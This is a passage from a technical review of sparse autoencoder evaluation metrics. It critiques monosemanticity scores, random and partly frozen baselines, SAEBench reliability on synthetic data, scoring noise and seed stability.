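*C* is the average overlap between the organ lists of two images, measured as the number of organs they share divided by the number that appear in either. *H* is the entropy of the organ counts, which is 0 if a single organ accounts for all of them and ln 121 if all 121 labelled organs are equally common. The score for an SAE is the average *M* of its ten best latents. These are the ranges over 32 SAE settings per network:

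| Network | Monosemanticity (*M*) | Reconstruction (*R*²) |
|---|---|---|
| BiomedParse, random weights | 0.038 to 0.202 | 0.587 to 0.915 |
| BiomedParse, trained | 0.036 to 0.394 | 0.890 to 0.941 |
| DINOv3, trained | 0.356 to 0.714 | 0.649 to 0.841 |

This score appears to pass where MS failed, but the two studies tested different things. Klotz and colleagues compared trained and untrained SAEs on a trained network, while Wesp and colleagues compared trained SAEs on trained and untrained networks. Unlike average MS, Wesp and colleagues' score relies on labels, as the matching score does, and averages only the ten best of up to 8,192 latents. To find out which difference matters, an evaluator could apply both scores to all four combinations of trained and untrained networks and SAEs.

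The large gap between DINOv3 and the random network also reflects differences in both training and architecture, because the random network has BiomedParse's architecture. The fair comparison is between the trained and random versions of BiomedParse, and their ranges overlap. Wesp and colleagues write that the random baseline falls well below both trained networks, but the ranges support this only for DINOv3. The trained BiomedParse might still score higher than the random version at each of the 32 settings, so comparing them setting by setting would be more informative than comparing their ranges.

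*M* also depends on how many labelled organs the body region contains. If a latent's top ten images all show the same two organs, *M* is 0.86, but if they all show the same ten organs, it is 0.52, although both latents are equally consistent. This gives an advantage to networks whose best latents respond to regions with few labelled organs.

A latent that responded to one patient's scan could also have a high *C* without representing any organ, because neighbouring slices show nearly the same organs. The dataset has 909,873 slices from only 1,844 scans, or about 493 per scan. Wesp and colleagues also compare *C* with its average for random sets of ten slices, but the slices in those sets mostly come from different scans, so few of them are neighbours. The random network is a better control here, because it probably maps neighbouring slices to similar embeddings too. Allowing only one slice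 per scan among the top ten would be better still.

Their classification results separate the networks more clearly. They measured how well classifiers could detect anatomy from the SAE's latents, using ROC-AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random image containing the anatomy above one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. SAEs on the random network reached 0.606 to 0.651, while the best settings reached about 0.82 for the trained BiomedParse and 0.85 for DINOv3. One random-network SAE had a reconstruction *R*² of 0.915, higher than any DINOv3 SAE, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the latents carry useful information.

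### SAEs with some of their weights frozen

In the second half of their study, Korznikov and colleagues kept some of an SAE's weights random and trained the rest. This evidence comes from language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, so it can't show how vision scores would behave. They used three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the encoding directions stay at their random starting values, and the encoder learns when each latent should fire.
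- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the encoding directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- **Frozen encoder:** the decoding directions stay random, and the SAE learns only the firing thresholds and the encoding directions.

The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Probing is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the one or five latents most informative about a concept. For the editing test, the researchers transfer latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model's answer for the country of Paris changes to Japan while its answer for the language spoken there stays French.

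| Score | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Probing, one latent | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Probing, five latents | 0.849 | 0.723 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
| Editing | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

On an automated test of explanations, the fully trained sparse autoencoder (SAE) scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one scored 0.88. Guessing would score 0.50. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

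Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, but for their headline figures they use the best baseline for each score. The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 for editing from the soft-frozen one. No single baseline is close to the fully trained SAEs on every score. Across all the networks and layers tested, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. With three seeds each, the lack of a significant difference in the rest is weak evidence that the baselines are as good.

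The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, the best of this SAE's 73,728 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.10 with a given concept in the layer's 2,304 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a true direction has practically no chance of lying within the permitted range of any latent, which rules out near-perfect recovery. But a latent could still get much closer to a concept than a random direction would.

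A stricter limit of 0.95 reduces the 0.6 to 0.31. The editing score then falls only to 0.681 and the one-latent probing score only to 0.637. This supports the researchers' main point that good scores don't require accurate encoding directions. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new type of SAE and reporting the gap for each score separately.

Their only vision evidence is a set of unscored pictures for latents in four layers of CLIP. Some trained latents looked clearer than random ones in two of the layers, but many in the other two remained ambiguous. A straightforward next experiment would be to run the same baselines on a vision SAE and score them with the matching score and TAPAScore.

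### Comparing benchmark scores with known recovery

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used synthetic data to test the scores from SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs on real language models. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, five types at seven levels of sparsity, each with 4,096 latents for 16,384 known concepts. He measured how well each SAE recovered the true concepts, using MCC for their directions and F1 for when they fire, then checked whether the benchmark scores ranked the SAEs in the same order.

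He could reproduce three benchmarks on synthetic data. One is sparse probing, the classifier test described above. The other two remove latents:

- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a classifier trained on biased data. In a vision version, every wolf photograph would show snow and no other photograph would. The evaluator removes the *N* latents most associated with snow and measures how much of the accuracy lost to the bias returns.
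- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** starts with classifiers for several related classes. The evaluator removes the *N* latents that matter most to one class and subtracts the average damage to the other classifiers from the damage to that one.

These are the rank correlations with true recovery:

| Benchmark score | Directions (MCC) | Firing (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, single concepts, 16 latents | 0.49 | −0.22 |
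| Probing, combinations of concepts, 16 latents | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | −0.64 | −0.42 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.60 | −0.49 |

With 10 latents removed, the oracle scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, even though its directions and activations are exactly right. SCR otherwise looks acceptable at this setting. The oracle probably scored low because it needs only one latent for a concept such as snow, so removing ten also removes nine other concepts. An SAE that spreads snow over ten latents loses less unrelated information. This would also explain why better SAEs score worse when the evaluator removes 500 latents.

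TPP failed a different control. Chanin also ran TPP on concepts so rare that a dictionary of 4,096 latents would not be expected to learn them. On these concepts, the score should be unrelated to recovery. With 10 latents removed, TPP's correlation with MCC was 0.42 on the rare concepts and −0.03 on the common ones.

Probing did best, but its accuracy was close to the maximum on easy tests, even for SAEs that differed in quality. With 16 latents and single concepts, almost every trained SAE had an accuracy above 0.99, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Using combinations of concepts made the test harder and brought its ranking of the SAEs closer to their ranking by true recovery.

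Chanin's criterion for a successful benchmark may be too generous, because the benchmark only has to follow either MCC or F1. In his data, MCC tends to rise or stay level as more latents are active, while F1 mostly falls. A score that only measured the number of active latents could therefore correlate positively with MCC and negatively with F1, and two rows of the table show this pattern. Computing the correlation separately at each sparsity level would show whether the score measures anything else.

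Chanin repeated the test on three altered versions of the synthetic data, where SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. He treats this as further evidence that SCR is unreliable, but the oracle result is stronger evidence. Each altered version had only five trained SAEs, and a rank correlation based on five items is so imprecise that −0.10 and 0.90 are both compatible with a true correlation of 0.65.

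He also ran two of the degraded controls on a real language model, again on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

| Score | Trained SAE | Encoding directions shuffled | Fully random SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automated explanations | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
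| Editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the encoding directions doesn't change the probing and explanation scores beyond noise, because these scores use only the latents' activations. The same must be true of many vision scores, including IoU, MS, the matching score and TAPAScore. None of these scores can show that a latent's encoding direction is right. Checking the direction requires a score that adds it to an activation or removes it from one.

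The random SAE also sets a high floor. A probing accuracy of 0.744 looks respectable until one knows that random weights achieve it.

SCR does well in this table because both controls reduce it to about zero, but it failed the oracle test. Degraded controls test only whether a score is lower for bad units. The synthetic half of the audit matters because it tests whether a score can separate a good SAE from a perfect one. TPP's drop is less certain than it looks in the table, because the trained SAE's score had a standard deviation of 0.029 over three runs.

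In the editing row, a fully random SAE scored 0.291, while Korznikov and colleagues' partly frozen SAEs scored 0.554 to 0.728 on the same layer of the same language model. The comparison is rough because the SAEs and settings differ, but it suggests that the trainable weights in the partly frozen baselines account for much of their success.

Chanin couldn't test automated explanations or editing on synthetic data, because the concepts have no names and there is no language model to edit. Several vision scores would be easier to test. The known concept amounts can serve as labels for the matching score. For MS, an evaluator could compute the similarity of two artificial activations from their true concept amounts instead of using a judge model, then check whether SAEs that recover the concepts better get higher scores.

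### Noise from rescoring and retraining

A score can rank the controls correctly and still be too noisy to compare two good methods. Chanin measured one source of noise by running each benchmark five times on the same SAE and changing only the random seed. If *s* is the standard deviation over these runs, two SAEs scored once each must differ by about

2.78 × √2 × *s* ≈ 3.93*s*

before the difference is significant at the 5% level. The factor √2 appears because both scores are noisy, and 2.78 is the critical value of the *t*-distribution for an *s* estimated from five runs.

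| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated explanations | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

Averaging several runs per SAE lowers the threshold. The paper's shortcuts are 1.6*s* for three runs and 1.0*s* for five, but its formula gives about 2.3*s* and 1.5*s*. Anyone using the shortcuts would therefore accept differences that are too small.

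These thresholds cover only the noise from scoring one SAE repeatedly. Training the same kind of SAE again gives a different dictionary, which may score higher or lower. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE on a language model, three times each. He then estimated how much of the variation in each score came from the variant, the training seed and the point in training at which he measured it. Only seven of the 34 scores differed reliably between variants. For probing with a single latent on the standard datasets, the variant accounted for 5% of the variation and the training seed for 71%, so a comparison that trained each variant once would mostly have measured differences between seeds.

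Four of those seven were basic measures such as reconstruction error and the share of live latents. The variants ranked in the same order on reconstruction for every seed, but the synthetic tests showed that reconstruction can be good even when recovery is almost zero. A trustworthy score needs both low noise and a demonstrated link to recovery.

Another check that takes little extra work is to score copies of an SAE saved at several points during training. In Chanin's language-model experiments, SCR and TPP with 500 latents removed both fell as training continued, even though reconstruction and probing improved. Training could damage some property of the SAE, so a fall like this doesn't prove that the score is wrong, but an evaluator should find the cause before using the score to choose between methods.

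### Do two training runs find the same directions?

Researchers also use agreement between training runs as evidence about the directions themselves. They usually train a method twice with different random seeds, match the two sets of directions, and report either the average cosine similarity or the share of matches above a threshold. Chanin mentions one such score, PW-MCC, which Song and colleagues proposed in 2025. It applies the MCC to two learned dictionaries instead of a learned one and a true one.

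Agreement is often low. Chanin cites a 2025 study by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds shared only about 30% of their features. In a 2026 vision study by Colin and colleagues, only about half of the CLIP and DINOv3 latents passed a similarity threshold of 0.5. Synthetic tests by Nelson and colleagues, also from 2026, suggest that the encoder, not the data, sometimes causes the low agreement.

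Low stability doesn't prove that the directions are wrong. Suppose a network has 16,384 concepts and each SAE correctly finds a random 4,096 of them. Two SAEs would share 25% of their directions on average, even though all their directions are correct. In practice, SAEs are more likely to find frequent concepts, so two accurate SAEs should overlap more than this.

High stability is also weak evidence of recovery, because a method can make the same mistake every time. On the three-concept toy data, k-means would return nearly the same wrong directions on every run. An SAE could learn the same merged "winter forest" direction from every seed.

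Two runs can also agree because they share starting weights. Korznikov and colleagues found that after 5% of training, one SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, while most of its encoding directions were still close to their random starting values. Two runs that start with the same weights and differ only in the order of the data may therefore agree because neither has moved far, so each run needs its own starting weights. If the decoder were frozen, two runs with the same starting weights would have identical encoding directions, all of them random.

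Stability scores should also be compared with a chance level. With 7,680 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest one to a given direction has a cosine of about 0.15, well below the threshold of 0.5. But if nearly all the variation in the activations lies in 100 dimensions and the SAE's directions stay within them, the cosine expected by chance rises to about 0.42. A stricter control is to train two SAEs on Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. The noise contains no concepts, so any agreement between these SAEs comes from the mean and covariance.

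An evaluator can measure how well stability predicts accuracy by training several SAEs on synthetic data that resembles her network's activations. She then compares the stable and unstable latents by their cosines with the true directions. If the stable latents are much more accurate, she has some reason to prefer them on the real network. If the two groups are about equally accurate, discarding the unstable latents would remove real concepts without making the remaining dictionary more reliable.
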